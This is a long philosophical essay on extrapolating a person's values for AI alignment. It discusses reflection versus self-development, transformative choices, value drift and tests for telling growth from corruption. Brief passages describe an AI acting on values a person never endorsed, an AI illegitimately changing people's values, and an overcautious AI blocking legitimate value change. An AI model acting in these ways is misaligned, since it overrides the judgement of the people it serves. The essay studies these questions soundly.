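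They suggest a parliament instead, adapting an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Hanna, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of them sit in the parliament, where they vote on her behalf and trade favours with one another. No member has to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia, and voting gives a definite way to combine their views. The authors offer the parliament only as a way of finding out what Hanna values, and it would be strange as a definition of what is good for her. They would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had voted.

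They also admit several weaknesses. The parliament may not avoid the problem of advisors who think Hanna better off dead. No member can compare her own life with all the others from the inside, so members may overrate or underrate parts of it. If most of the possible lives would drive Hanna mad and members are chosen at random, most of the members could be mad when they vote. Simulating people accurately may also create beings to whom the programmers have obligations.

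Using the parliament also means giving up the claim that reflection is enough. Its members include the nun and the auctioneer, who became who they are through self-development, and Hanna at twenty-two may not share the standards of either. She might accept the result because she thinks the voting rules are fair, in which case her present standards support the method, though not necessarily every speech in the debate. Someone who believes that only reflection can represent a person's values would have to admit only members with Hanna's present dispositions, and would then lose most of the insight the parliament was meant to provide.

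### Why idealise at all?

Each of these accounts corrects a person's desires before using them to determine what is good for her. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what justifies the correction. Replacing a watch's flat battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be correct and a flat battery would not matter. Correcting someone's desires likewise makes sense if they detect a good that exists independently of them. Subjectivists deny that there is such a good, because they think a person's desires make things good for her. They can reply that corrected desires give more believable answers, but Enoch thinks a correction needs a better justification than producing the answers a theory's supporters wanted.

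Smith makes a related complaint about theories descended from David Hume, which base reasons on desires. He sees nothing in them that justifies favoring what a person wants to want over whichever desire is stronger. This matters here because Yudkowsky's procedure follows Fred's wish to be free of hatred and overrides the hatred. If both are simply things Fred wants, it is not obvious why the wish should take priority.

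Sobel, replying to Enoch, argues that the desires themselves give us a reason to correct them. A woman might desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would make each other miserable. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, so in one sense she doesn't want the marriage she would actually get. An informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate and vary the order of the flavours so that she tastes what each one is really like, and they can do this without knowing which she will prefer. The correction does track independent facts, but they are facts about the options rather than about what is good.

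Enoch also argues that actual desires have a stronger claim to count, because a person's good should suit her as she is now. Sobel answers that people don't feel alienated when locals tell them which restaurants are good. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to the child's own tastes, even if the child does not want the food yet. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. In his original paper, he had conceded that his objection does not apply to subjectivists who openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel observes that many subjectivists do.

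Sobel's reply is convincing for ice cream and for the doomed marriage. Although he did not intend it to, it also supports relying on reflection, because it justifies adding accurate information and gives no reason to make anyone kinder or braver. But the reply requires what Henry Sidgwick described as a perfect forecast of each option, emotional as well as intellectual, and Sobel had argued in 1994 that nobody could have such a forecast for all her possible lives. He grants that this may be a serious problem for full-information accounts, though he still considers theories based on informed desire the most plausible available.

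The parent's plea also raises a problem for the first premise. The child does not yet want the food, and it is connected to her only by how she would respond after trying it. Similarly, the man who is bored by string quartets would love them after years of training. If a liking that someone could acquire is enough to connect a thing to what she already cares about, the first premise no longer rules out the results of self-development, and if it isn't enough, the premise also rules out the unfamiliar food. The cases do differ, since a mouthful leaves the child's tastes as they were and the training changes the man's. But this difference concerns how the liking comes about, not whether it rests on what he cares about now.

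### Letting the person choose how to reflect

In a more recent account, Lukas Gloor, who writes about metaethics, leaves many of these decisions to the person herself. He separates a reflection environment, which is everything she could use to think her values through, from a reflection strategy, which is how she uses it. In his favourite environment, she lives somewhere comfortable, perhaps a mansion by a lake, with unlimited time. A superintelligent AI adviser explains philosophy to her and tries not to push any values on her. She can talk to simulated historical figures, or run a copy of herself to see what she would have believed if she had read the same authors in a different order. She decides when to stop, then writes down her values, and these count as her idealised values.

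She can also give a copy sharper reasoning or unfamiliar emotions and have it report back. Her present self still decides, as with the one-evening dose of empathy. But if a copy has had an experience that it cannot put into a report, Gloor also lets her give it the authority to choose her values. She has then consented to the copy's choice, but her own standards, which helped to create the copy, may no longer constrain it. Gloor recognises that she would have to ask whether she still trusted this new version of herself.

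Her answer may also depend on how she arranges the environment. Years alone by the lake could make her lonely, while inviting friends could make her more sympathetic to their values. If the outside world is paused, nobody is hungry or ill while she reflects, and she may never develop the sense of urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to a cause. She must also decide how firmly to hold her present convictions. A conservative strategy protects some of them from revision, while an open-minded one postpones forming convictions to learn as much as possible. Gloor thinks neither is best for everyone. He asks why, if she is competent to make all these choices before reflecting, she should not settle some of her values beforehand too.

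Open-minded reflection may also never produce a single answer. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if all the facts about her beliefs and psychology do not determine a single set of values as hers. He does not consider this a fault, as long as she understands her situation and would not want to reflect differently because of it. He concludes that at some point she may have to commit to a view instead of waiting to discover it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who criticises treating idealised selves as authorities, reaches the same conclusion.

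Hanna might therefore spend a century by the lake and still find nothing in her values that ranks the convent above the auction house. She could then just pick one and make it her own. An AI that picked for her would be adding a preference that she had not reached through reflection.

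## The argument that some values need personal change

After her century by the lake, Hanna might know more about convents than most bishops do. She could have read the rule of every religious order and questioned a thousand simulated nuns, and she might still not value silence as a woman does who has lived in it for forty years. The case for including self-development in an extrapolation starts from values of this kind:

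1. Only someone who has come to hold certain values can fully grasp them.
2. Coming to hold them changes how a person judges.
3. Some of these values belong among her idealised values.

If all three are true, reflection by her present self leaves something out.

The first premise relies on the difference between judging that something is worth valuing and actually valuing it, as with the feminist who concluded that she ought to value activism but still didn't care about it. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard 2017) builds on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, in which someone who values a thing believes that it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and feels that these responses are warranted. The feminist has at most the belief, and because she lacks the rest, she has a limited understanding of what she believes.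 For example, someone who enjoys a painting's composition understands why the painting is good partly through that enjoyment.

On this account, the second premise is almost true by definition. A person's emotional responses are among the dispositions she uses to judge, so gaining a new value changes $D$ to some extent as well as $V$.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. A defender of reflection can say that values Hanna might acquire are not hers. But she acquired her present values in much the same way. At twenty-two she may love swimming in cold lakes, which she hated at twelve, and an AI that had extrapolated her values at twelve by reflection alone would have missed this. The defender has to explain why her past growth counts and her future growth does not. He can answer that her past growth actually happened. That settles which values she has now, but extrapolation is meant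 to find the values she would have under better conditions, and those conditions have not occurred either.

### The dilemma of self-creation

A more general argument, which Callard adapts from Galen Strawson's attack on moral responsibility, gives reason to doubt that anyone can acquire a new value through her own doing. If the new value follows from her old values, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or from outside.

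Suppose a man who values his health takes up rowing to keep fit. He has found a new means to an end he already had. Now suppose he had always detested rowing and came to love it. His concern for his health can't fully explain this change, since he could instead have kept detesting rowing and come to care less about his health. If he cared about his health more than he detested rowing, his old values determined the change, and if nothing determined it, he was just lucky. One might say that he created himself earlier, when he first came to value his health, but the same question arises about that change. Going further back leads to younger selves, who are less able to create anything, and eventually to a baby.

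Reflection can reach a value that follows from the old ones, but an extrapolation procedure that produces any other value seems to have imposed it. If there were no cases in between, it would be hard to see how the third premise could be true.

Callard thinks people can gain values that neither follow from their existing values nor arise at random. Her continuity requirement is that the standards for one self must derive from the standards for the other, so that the change isn't random. Her novelty requirement is that the later self must have some value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. These conflict only if the earlier self has to supply the standards, and Callard proposes that the later self supplies them. In what she calls aspiration, the earlier self tries to live up to a person she does not yet fully understand, and hopes that this person will approve of her. This doesn't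 require backwards causation, because the learner's present desires cause her to enrol in the class or move to the city, and the later self only provides the standard for judging those desires.

### Learning to like music

The learner can start because people often grasp a value partly before they grasp it fully. Callard's example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relax him or impress anyone, and it takes time and money from things he already cares about. He couldn't convincingly say that he is doing it for the intrinsic value of music, because he has only an inkling of that value so far. Perhaps a slow movement on a friend's car radio once held his attention for a minute, and he noticed that the friend had stopped talking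 to listen.

At first Bill behaves nothing like a music lover. Callard describes a learner who wants her teacher's approval, arranges to meet a friend at the concert so that she won't go to a film instead, and pinches herself to stay awake. The pinching suggests that she doesn't yet appreciate the music, and it makes sense only as a step towards listening without it. Bill can't yet tell whether he is listening well, so he relies on his teacher's judgement. After a year, he might notice unprompted that the opening tune has returned in a minor key, and be annoyed by a recording that hurries it. He might even disagree with his teacher about the tempo. Looking back, he would say that he had hardly known what he was looking for.

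Callard contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. She stopped being a vegetarian while visiting relatives in Hungary, who put meat in everything, because she valued hospitality and thought a good guest should enjoy what her hosts cook. Her feelings about meat had to change, so this was self-development, but she knew beforehand what she would gain. A procedure could derive the change from her commitment to being a good guest, but it could not derive Bill's love of quartets from anything comparable.

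Callard imagines a stubborn opponent who says that Bill's faint liking for the tune on the radio was already a value, and that it explains his later progress just as hospitality explains the meat. Callard replies that such a faint liking supports him about as well as the spongy mud of a swamp, and she admits that this metaphor needs an argument. Her argument is the example of college. A student goes to college partly to find out what is worth wanting, unlike an ideal shopper, who knows what she wants before she enters the shop. The student also insists on directing her own education without knowing quite what it will give her, unlike a small child, whom parents and teachers improve for reasons the child needn't understand.

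This shows that people do pursue ends they cannot yet describe. It is weaker evidence that their reasons come from their later selves, because Bill starts with an ordinary reason for taking a class, that there is more in the music than he can hear. His minute in the car may explain why he enrolled, but it doesn't contain his later preference between two recordings of the same quartet. A model of Bill that only thought about that minute, even for a century, would never arrive at that preference. The argument for self-development needs only this last point, so it can survive even if Callard is wrong about where the learner's reasons come from.

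### Choices one cannot picture

Having a first child is hard to undo, and the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people can't choose it rationally in the way they usually try to, by imagining what being a parent would be like for them and comparing it with staying childless. In decision theory, a rational chooser weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and prefers the option with the highest expected value. Someone who can't estimate how good or bad parenthood would be for her can't do this calculation.

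Paul supports this with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room and has learnt everything science can teach about colour. She learns what red looks like only when she leaves and sees something red. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand whether the sight would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position, because having a child of one's own is unlike any other experience.

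Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learnt without it, and personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. For most people, having a child is both. A person who stays childless because of how she imagines parenthood is relying on the same kind of guess as someone who has children for that reason, so the argument doesn't favour having children.

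Paul probably overstates how little people can know. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to her argument, points out that a new experience can resemble familiar ones, and that these resemblances are often enough for a person to estimate how desirable she would find it. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) argues that what an experience will be like depends on other facts about it and the person having it, and that she can learn these facts in advance. If this is right, an AI with a detailed model of someone might make a very good forecast.

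But a forecast removes only the ignorance. Suppose an AI correctly tells a woman who loves her quiet flat that, a year after giving birth, she would rather have her daughter there than the quiet. She now knows what she would prefer as a mother, but she can still ask why that preference should count when she currently prefers the quiet. Better prediction therefore helps an extrapolation procedure deal with what Paul calls epistemic transformation, but not with personal transformation.

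### Weighing present and later selves

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) argues that a person's present and future values should both count when they make a decision. In a 2021 summary of the book for the blog Open for Debate, he describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the collective until the next self takes over. Because its decisions affect later selves, it has something like a moral duty to give their values some weight, though it may be allowed to give its own a bit more. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. Pettigrew does not think these duties fix the exact weights.

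Formally, Pettigrew's rule combines a person's current beliefs about what will happen with a weighted average of how her different selves value each outcome. In one of his cases, Aneri must choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer for the council. Police work leaves very little room for self-direction, which she would find frustrating with her present values. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more. The police job would then suit her new values very slightly better than the conservation job suits her present ones.

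Pettigrew gives no numbers at this point, but suppose that Aneri rates each life out of 10. She now gives conservation 8 and the police 3. As a conservation officer she would still give conservation 8, and as a police officer with altered values she would give the police 9. Leave her past selves aside, and let $w$ be the weight of her present self and $1-w$ the weight of her later self. Conservation then scores 8 whatever the weights are, while the police job scores

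$$3w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 6w.$$

With equal weights, the police job scores 6 and Aneri should choose conservation. The police job wins only if her present self has less than a sixth of the weight. She also can't be sure that her values will adapt. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will, and a 20 per cent chance that she will go on rating the police 3, the expected score is

$$0.8(9-6w) + 0.2 \times 3 = 7.8 - 4.8w,$$

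which is below 8 even if her present self has no weight at all. Both sums assume that a 9 from the later Aneri means the same as a 9 from the present one, and Pettigrew gives a whole chapter to whether anyone can make such comparisons.

The rule explains how it can be rational to adopt a child without much wanting one now. It helps Hanna less. If she is indifferent at twenty-two, and the nun would rate the convent as highly as the auctioneer would rate the auction house, the two lives tie whatever the weights. Using the rule to extrapolate values raises a different problem, because the later selves may never exist. Aneri owes her later self something because that self will have to do the job every day. If an AI models a Hanna who has spent forty years in a convent, and the real Hanna never joins one, it is hard to say what she owes the nun. What the nun has noticed may still be worth hearing,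 but then the procedure is treating her reports as evidence and needs some reason to believe them.

Giving weight to later selves also lets whoever changes a person's values benefit from the change. In a paper on nudges, the small interventions governments use to steer people's choices, Pettigrew discusses people who approve of a nudge afterwards only because it has changed their values. A persuasive enough intervention could create the approval that then counts in its favour, so the rule needs separate tests for which changes are acceptable.

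### What in a person can become wise?

Callard, Paul and Pettigrew all assume that a person can grow. An extrapolation procedure works on a model of a person, and Alex Flint, who writes about AI alignment, asks whether that model could grow too. He agrees with Yudkowsky that a powerful AI should take its direction from the wisdom people develop as they mature, but he objects that CEV has no theory of what in a person can become wise.

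One of Flint's four thought experiments concerns a robot vacuum cleaner that has a map of the house, a method for planning routes and the clear goal of cleaning the floor. It ought to be very easy to extrapolate. Its designers could give it an accurate floor plan of the whole Earth and a faster planning method, and it would then vacuum the Earth. However long it ran, it would never gain a broader view of its situation or learn anything new about its goal. Flint hopes for more when a person grows wiser. Someone who has spent her life obeying the customs of her home town should come to see what those customs are good for and where they stop mattering, not just get better at obeying them.

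The faster planning method improves the robot's abilities, which are part of its $D$, but leaves its values unchanged. So replacing $D$ with a more capable $D'$ isn't enough to produce new values. Human values, unlike the robot's, are vague and conflict with one another, which gives even pure reflection something to work on. Flint thinks nobody has explained whether humans also have some further capacity, or what it consists of.

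Flint also imagines a table of how often each English word follows each other word in his Twitter posts. The table is a kind of model of him, but no technique could extrapolate it into a wise Flint, because it lacks whatever in him might have become wise. A large language model trained on someone's posts would capture much more, but Flint doesn't know how anyone would tell whether it had captured enough.

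The same could happen with Bill. A model might predict his votes, his purchases and his opinions of other people, yet lack whatever took him from pinching himself to hearing the tune return. The modelled Bill would still be bored after a thousand years of concerts, and the procedure would leave music out of his idealised values. Flint fears that designers would not notice such a mistake, because they expect even a wise answer to look strange and so would not be alarmed by a nonsensical one.

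Designers could let an AI work out the details by finding out what people mean when they ask for a wiser version of themselves. Flint replies that if people have no clear idea of what they mean, the AI will not find one. He is asking for a theory and has not shown that CEV would fail, and the writings on CEV do not claim to give full instructions for building it. He also has not shown that every gain in wisdom involves a change of character. But if he is right, designers cannot add self-development to an extrapolation just by running the model for longer.

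### Can reflection authorise development?

A defender of reflection can accept nearly all of this. Her best reply is that a wish to grow is itself a present value, like Fred's wish to stop hating Steve, so a procedure that carries out that wish follows reflection.

The reply works well for Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters. He values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and talks about, and he regards joking with friends as a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He thinks his friend Gail strikes the right balance, and he is sure that if he spent more time with her he would gradually become more like her. Giang can picture the result because Gail is already an example of it. His wish also limits the change, since he doesn't want to give up his preference for seriousness. If a year with Gail left him unable to discuss serious matters without joking,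 he could object by the same standard he used when he chose to spend time with her.

Bill's wish to hear what his friend heard in the car gives him much less to check the outcome against. If he finished the class able to name forty composers but still bored by all of them, he could say it had failed. But his wish doesn't determine whether he should prefer Haydn to Wagner, or how many evenings a week he should spend on music. It also neither supports nor rules out his going to concerts so often that he rarely sees his friends.

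A more general wish might cover more changes. In her book *Transformative Experience*, Paul suggested that a person could rationally choose such a change if she had a higher-order preference for acquiring new preferences. Callard objects that this reason is "paradoxically promiscuous", since it would favour having a child and emigrating equally. If a procedure used only someone's wish to grow, that wish could be cited as permission to develop her in any direction. The defender does better to appeal to an inkling, which is specific. Bill's inkling gives him a reason to take up music but not to emigrate.

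An inkling can justify a first step, and the person who has taken that step can approve another. Philosophers often compare the self to a boat that its sailors must rebuild at sea, because nobody can step outside her own character to repair it. Callard points out that the sailors could turn a rowing boat into a warship, plank by plank, without reaching land. Bill approves of the first class, after ten classes he approves of the subscription, and after three years he decides which friends to see less of. Some version of Bill has approved every change, but the man who heard the radio approved only the first class, much as the original person in Yudkowsky's repeated redefinition of wisdom chooses only the first definition.

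People can even come to reject the wish that led them to their later standards. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh wants to write a great novel, but writing it would raise her literary standards, so the finished book would meet her present standards but not her new ones. She would regret writing it, but if she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards and wish she had. If Cheragh also wanted better taste, and asked an AI to act on what she would want once she had it, her improved self might tell the AI not to help with the novel. Although Cheragh authorised the improvement in her taste, it is much less clear that she authorised this advice.

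So the reply covers growth towards an unknown result only if approving a process is enough to give its results authority. People sometimes reason this way, as when they trust a good teacher to lead them to a result they can't yet foresee. But the starting self is then relying on the teacher and the method, and no longer checks the result against her own standards. A defender who requires this check can keep Giang's modest frivolity but has to give up most of what Bill learnt.

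The reply doesn't apply to people who have no inkling of the value in question. Callard observes that some people identify with not valuing something, and connect their indifference to music, for example, with being unpretentious. Such a man may be capable of becoming a devoted concert-goer, but he has no wish that would authorise the change. The third premise is also weakest here, because it is hard to say what makes music one of his idealised values. He would be glad of the change afterwards, but that isn't enough, because Yudkowsky's heroin addict is glad too. Callard thinks that parents and teachers may properly choose values for young children, who can't yet understand the choice, but that treating a college student this way is disrespectful. An AI that acted on the values the man would have as a concert-goer, when he had never felt drawn to concerts, would be treating him like a young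 child.

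## How to tell growth from corruption

Bill would be glad afterwards if an AI turned him into a concert-goer, but so would a man whom a cult turned into a believer. A procedure that lets people develop therefore needs a test that separates growth, such as Bill's love of music, from corruption, such as the believer's faith. The obvious test is endorsement, meaning that the person approves of their own change, but they may approve before the change, after it, or at each step along the way.

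### Asking the earlier self

The most cautious rule is to show a person the result before anything has changed and let her reject it. Yudkowsky considers a version for all of humanity, in which the programmers might appoint a tolerant, broad-minded Last Judge to look at the future the AI had worked out and approve or reject it. But he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 judging the America of 2000.

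Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone. Other white Americans might be horrified that federal law now forced every state to treat black people as people, instead of letting each state's white people vote on it. Even most abolitionists, Yudkowsky supposes, would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. A veto in 1800 could have prevented all of these changes. One person's values can change in a similar way. A man who despises his neighbours' religion at twenty may marry into it at forty, even though he would have vetoed the marriage when he was twenty.

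This example only persuades people who already prefer the values of 2000. A slaveholder would have called the whole change corruption. The test still fails, because a slaveholder who vetoes changes based on his own values can never learn from the test that those values are wrong. Yudkowsky expects that any future, however good, would contain something that would horrify people alive today too.

A fairer version of the test would let the earlier self hear the arguments first. If the arguments convinced him, the change would be reflection, with no development to test. If he first had to live among black neighbours for ten years, the man who approved would no longer be the earlier self. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a safe design needs a Last Judge. He pictures the judge looking at weeping parents whose infants have not grown into ordinary humans, and reading wise justifications for the outcome.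 Yudkowsky says that he would not get all ten right if he faced ten such questions.

### Asking the later self

If we test a change in values by asking whether the later self approves of it, abolition passes, because the Americans of 2000 mostly approve of it, but almost every other change would pass too. In an example from Ammann, Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Elsa comes to love jazz and is presumably grateful, since effective indoctrination would also keep members from resenting how they came to love it.

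Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that the later self's approval is too easy to get to show that a change was growth. Anyone who could brainwash a person into wanting only paperclips could probably also make her regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Carlsmith also gives a case that's harder to judge. A novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The book contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She thinks of it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live. Knowing this in advance doesn't settle whether she should read it.

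Requiring both selves to approve would keep the altruist away from the novel. It would also preserve the veto of 1800 and so reject some of the most important changes that a test should allow. Modest changes that a person already wants, such as Giang's taste for frivolity, would pass easily.

### Asking at every step

A compromise is to divide the change into small steps and let the self at each step decide whether to take the next one. This avoids the need to judge a distant future and prevents a jump straight to a brainwashed state. Scott Alexander's blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) shows how this approach can go wrong.

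Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then they offer him the same money for a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. Perhaps he would stop after five pills, trusting himself to keep his ideals at 95 per cent of his original reluctance. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill already cares slightly less about pacifism. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a later self who is five points less reluctant to kill, he will keep taking pills until he is a murderer.

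Alexander subtracts a point for each pill. If each pill instead keeps 99 per cent of whatever reluctance is left, the fraction remaining after $n$ pills is

$$0.99^n.$$

About 95 per cent remains after 5 pills, half after 69, about 37 per cent after 100, and less than 1 per cent after 500. Smaller steps don't help if there are proportionally more of them. A thousand steps that each keep 99.9 per cent also leave about 37 per cent, because $(1-1/n)^n$ approaches $1/e \approx 0.368$ as $n$ grows.

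Gandhi takes each pill for the money and doesn't think that less pacifism would be an improvement. A stricter test might require each self to approve of the change for its own sake. Gandhi would then refuse the first pill, but other people's values could still change a great deal. Suppose a magistrate thinks she is slightly too lenient and becomes a little harsher. A year later, by her new standard, she again thinks she is slightly too lenient. After thirty years she is sending people to prison for stealing apples, and she has approved every step because she thought it made her a better magistrate. This is value drift, a change in values that the person at the start neither chose nor would have approved.

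Alexander's remedy is a fence, a limit that Gandhi commits to in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who must destroy them if he takes a sixth. An extrapolation procedure could likewise set a maximum distance from a person's starting values and ignore any later self who wanted to go further. This restores the earlier self's veto in a weaker form. An American of 1800 who swore to keep 95 per cent of his opinions would probably have stopped well before accepting interracial marriage. Some of the progress between 1800 and 2000 also came in small steps that people approved at the time, so approval at each step can't by itself distinguish that progress from what happens to Gandhi.

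### Judging how the change came about

Ammann calls a change legitimate or illegitimate depending on the process that produced it. The terms come from political philosophy, where a government may be legitimate because of how it came to power, even if its policies are bad. Ammann compares Elsa with Daniel, who comes to love jazz by following an inkling through weeks of attentive listening, much as Bill came to love classical music. Daniel and Elsa end up with the same love of jazz, but most people would object only to how Elsa acquired hers.

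Ammann proposes that the person must determine the process herself. She must enter it freely and remain able to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have quit on any evening. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult's methods undermined her ability to leave. Ammann thinks a third case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley watches jazz videos supplied by a recommendation algorithm and becomes obsessed within a few weeks. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no prior inkling that jazz was worth pursuing, the company uses the algorithm to make money, and such platforms can make people watch compulsively. Ammann describes self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete account.

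To use this test, an extrapolation procedure would have to let the modelled person halt her development, and treat her decision as binding. It would also need a way to recognise manipulation. One clue that Carlsmith discusses is whether the same method would have worked with any message. If Elsa's cult could as easily have made her love accordions, its success is no evidence in favour of jazz. But people also become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The clue also fails to identify the egoist novel as manipulative, because the novel changes people through its content.

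Gandhi's case is also a problem for this test, because he takes every pill freely and could refuse the next one at any time. Ammann might reply that the pills damage Gandhi's ability to correct his course, because they weaken the reluctance that would make him stop. But Daniel also becomes less likely to give up jazz as he comes to love it. Any lasting change in values affects what would make a person want to stop, so the test needs a way to tell when this amounts to losing control. Fences don't solve the problem, because Gandhi's oath protects his original values by limiting what he can choose later.

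The test may also reject changes worth having. A reader of Ammann's argument compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous, so a person might wisely commit to going all the way. An infant can't choose or redirect its upbringing, and Ammann wants to examine parenting and education before developing the account further. Ammann accepts that the test sometimes forbids beneficial changes, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, but fears that giving up legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. An overcautious AI could also do harm. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, concludes that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing legitimately.

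### Why a process that approves of itself may stop in the wrong place

Each of these procedures also needs a rule for when to stop. A natural rule is to continue until the person no longer wants to revise her values, which is how people usually describe reflective equilibrium. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* why this rule guarantees little.

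Let $s_t$ stand for the person's beliefs, values and dispositions at step $t$, and let $F$ be the rule that produces the next step. The procedure stops at a state $s^*$ when

$$F(s^*) = s^*.$$

The starting point $s_0$ doesn't appear in this condition. The person's original values influence where she ends up, but the condition doesn't compare her final state with them. It establishes only that the final values are stable, so a disastrous version of CEV could satisfy it by ending with values that were perfectly coherent and had no tendency to change further.

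Armstrong adds that mistakes make such a procedure likely to stop too early. Suppose someone wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom. Balancing the two is a hard problem, and she could make it much easier at any point by dropping one. Her remaining values are then unlikely to give her a reason to take it up again. By the same arithmetic as Gandhi's pills, if each step carries a 1 per cent chance of losing a value for good, the chance of still having it after 100 steps is about 37 per cent.

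One possible remedy is to require the final values to be about as complex as human values are now, which Armstrong had also suggested elsewhere. This would catch someone who resolved every conflict by discarding a value. But a reader pointed out that a person who replaces separate moral rules for each race with one set for everybody makes her morality simpler as well as more consistent. The requirement might block that change, so it has the same problem with moral progress as the veto of 1800.

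Armstrong also lists staying close to the starting point and learning to recognise what bad stopping points have in common. Learning to recognise them requires someone to say what makes them bad, and a person who has reached one can't be relied on to do so. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as humanity ended up somewhere nice to live. But judging whether a place is nice also requires a standard other than the final self's approval.

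### Carlsmith's three problems

Carlsmith doubts that there is a correct test to find. He criticises the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. On this view, an idealisation can't get her values wrong, because its result determines what they are.

It would be easy to tell growth from corruption in Flint's robot vacuum cleaner, because its designers could make it cleverer and check that its goal hadn't changed. Human beings have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs rather than a single goal, and idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into definite values. A designer can't require idealisation to leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view those values aren't settled until idealisation is finished.

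The first problem is circularity, since choosing an idealisation already requires values. Even giving the person full information, which seems neutral, doesn't settle what she should do when two things she wants for their own sake conflict, so the designer has to add something more. He must decide how much weight a tidy principle should have against a strong intuition, or why she should judge when calm rather than agitated. If he leaves these questions to her, she may be undecided about them too. And if her present opinions about procedure are final, nothing can correct them. Some people would happily choose a procedure that made their convictions permanent before they learnt anything upsetting.

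Anyone who answers that such people would choose differently if they were more idealised has to say which idealisation they mean. Carlsmith compares that answer to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would select. More checking doesn't end the regress, because if ten copies of him thought for a thousand years and approved every step of one another's reasoning, he could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies thinking for a billion years.

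Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world of light bouncing between microscopic mirrored machines, which he says is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith can see the appeal of happy puppies in a field, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe is a wiser self or, in effect, an alien. Yudkowsky suggests being cautious in such cases by giving incomprehensible future selves more power to forbid things than to demand them. If they probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

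Carlsmith's second problem is indeterminacy. Several equally good idealisations may give different answers. Someone might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. Had he met somebody else, he might have ended up with different values, and perhaps the values of his better-informed selves would depend on similar accidents. Carlsmith doesn't think this makes idealisation useless, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. If none of his plausible idealised selves would devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, doing so would be a mistake, however much those selves disagreed about other things.

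The third problem, passivity, would remain even if every idealisation agreed. Suppose a man believes he should do whatever he would do with full information, and then he gets full information. He should now do whatever he would do, but what he would do is try to do what he should, so he is back where he started. He can escape by choosing, but from his theory he has only learned to look for a choice that another self has already made. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and the parts of him that led to it. He thinks people partly create their values by making such choices, and have to do so along the way rather than only once they have all the information, though their idealised selves can still advise them.

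### Small steps as a guide

Carlsmith argues against using idealisation to define value. He says that finding a process one would trust more than one's present judgement is a separate matter. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had sketched his own extrapolation procedure in 2012, responded in the comments on the essay. He agreed that idealisation doesn't work as a definition, but thought it a useful guide for people too busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another to work out what is good. They may be able to describe a version of themselves whom they would trust more, such as one who no longer faces extinction or destructive conflict. That version could then choose the next improvement better than they can. Taking small steps, with each version approving the next, would help them avoid jumping to some arbitrary self that happens to approve of itself.

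Gandhi also took small steps, but his pills corrected no error, whereas Christiano's guide is for the most obvious and urgent problems. Suppose a woman has to decide after a night shift whether to sell her late mother's house. It would be better to let her rested self decide, and hardly any version of her would disagree. Her rested self might then wait until she has spoken to her brother. If each of five such steps kept 99 per cent of what she cared about, she would still have about 95 per cent after all five. Christiano expects the guide to lose its value quickly once the obvious problems are fixed, because people must then decide which further idealisations are best. Carlsmith replied that this seemed a reasonable version to defer to.

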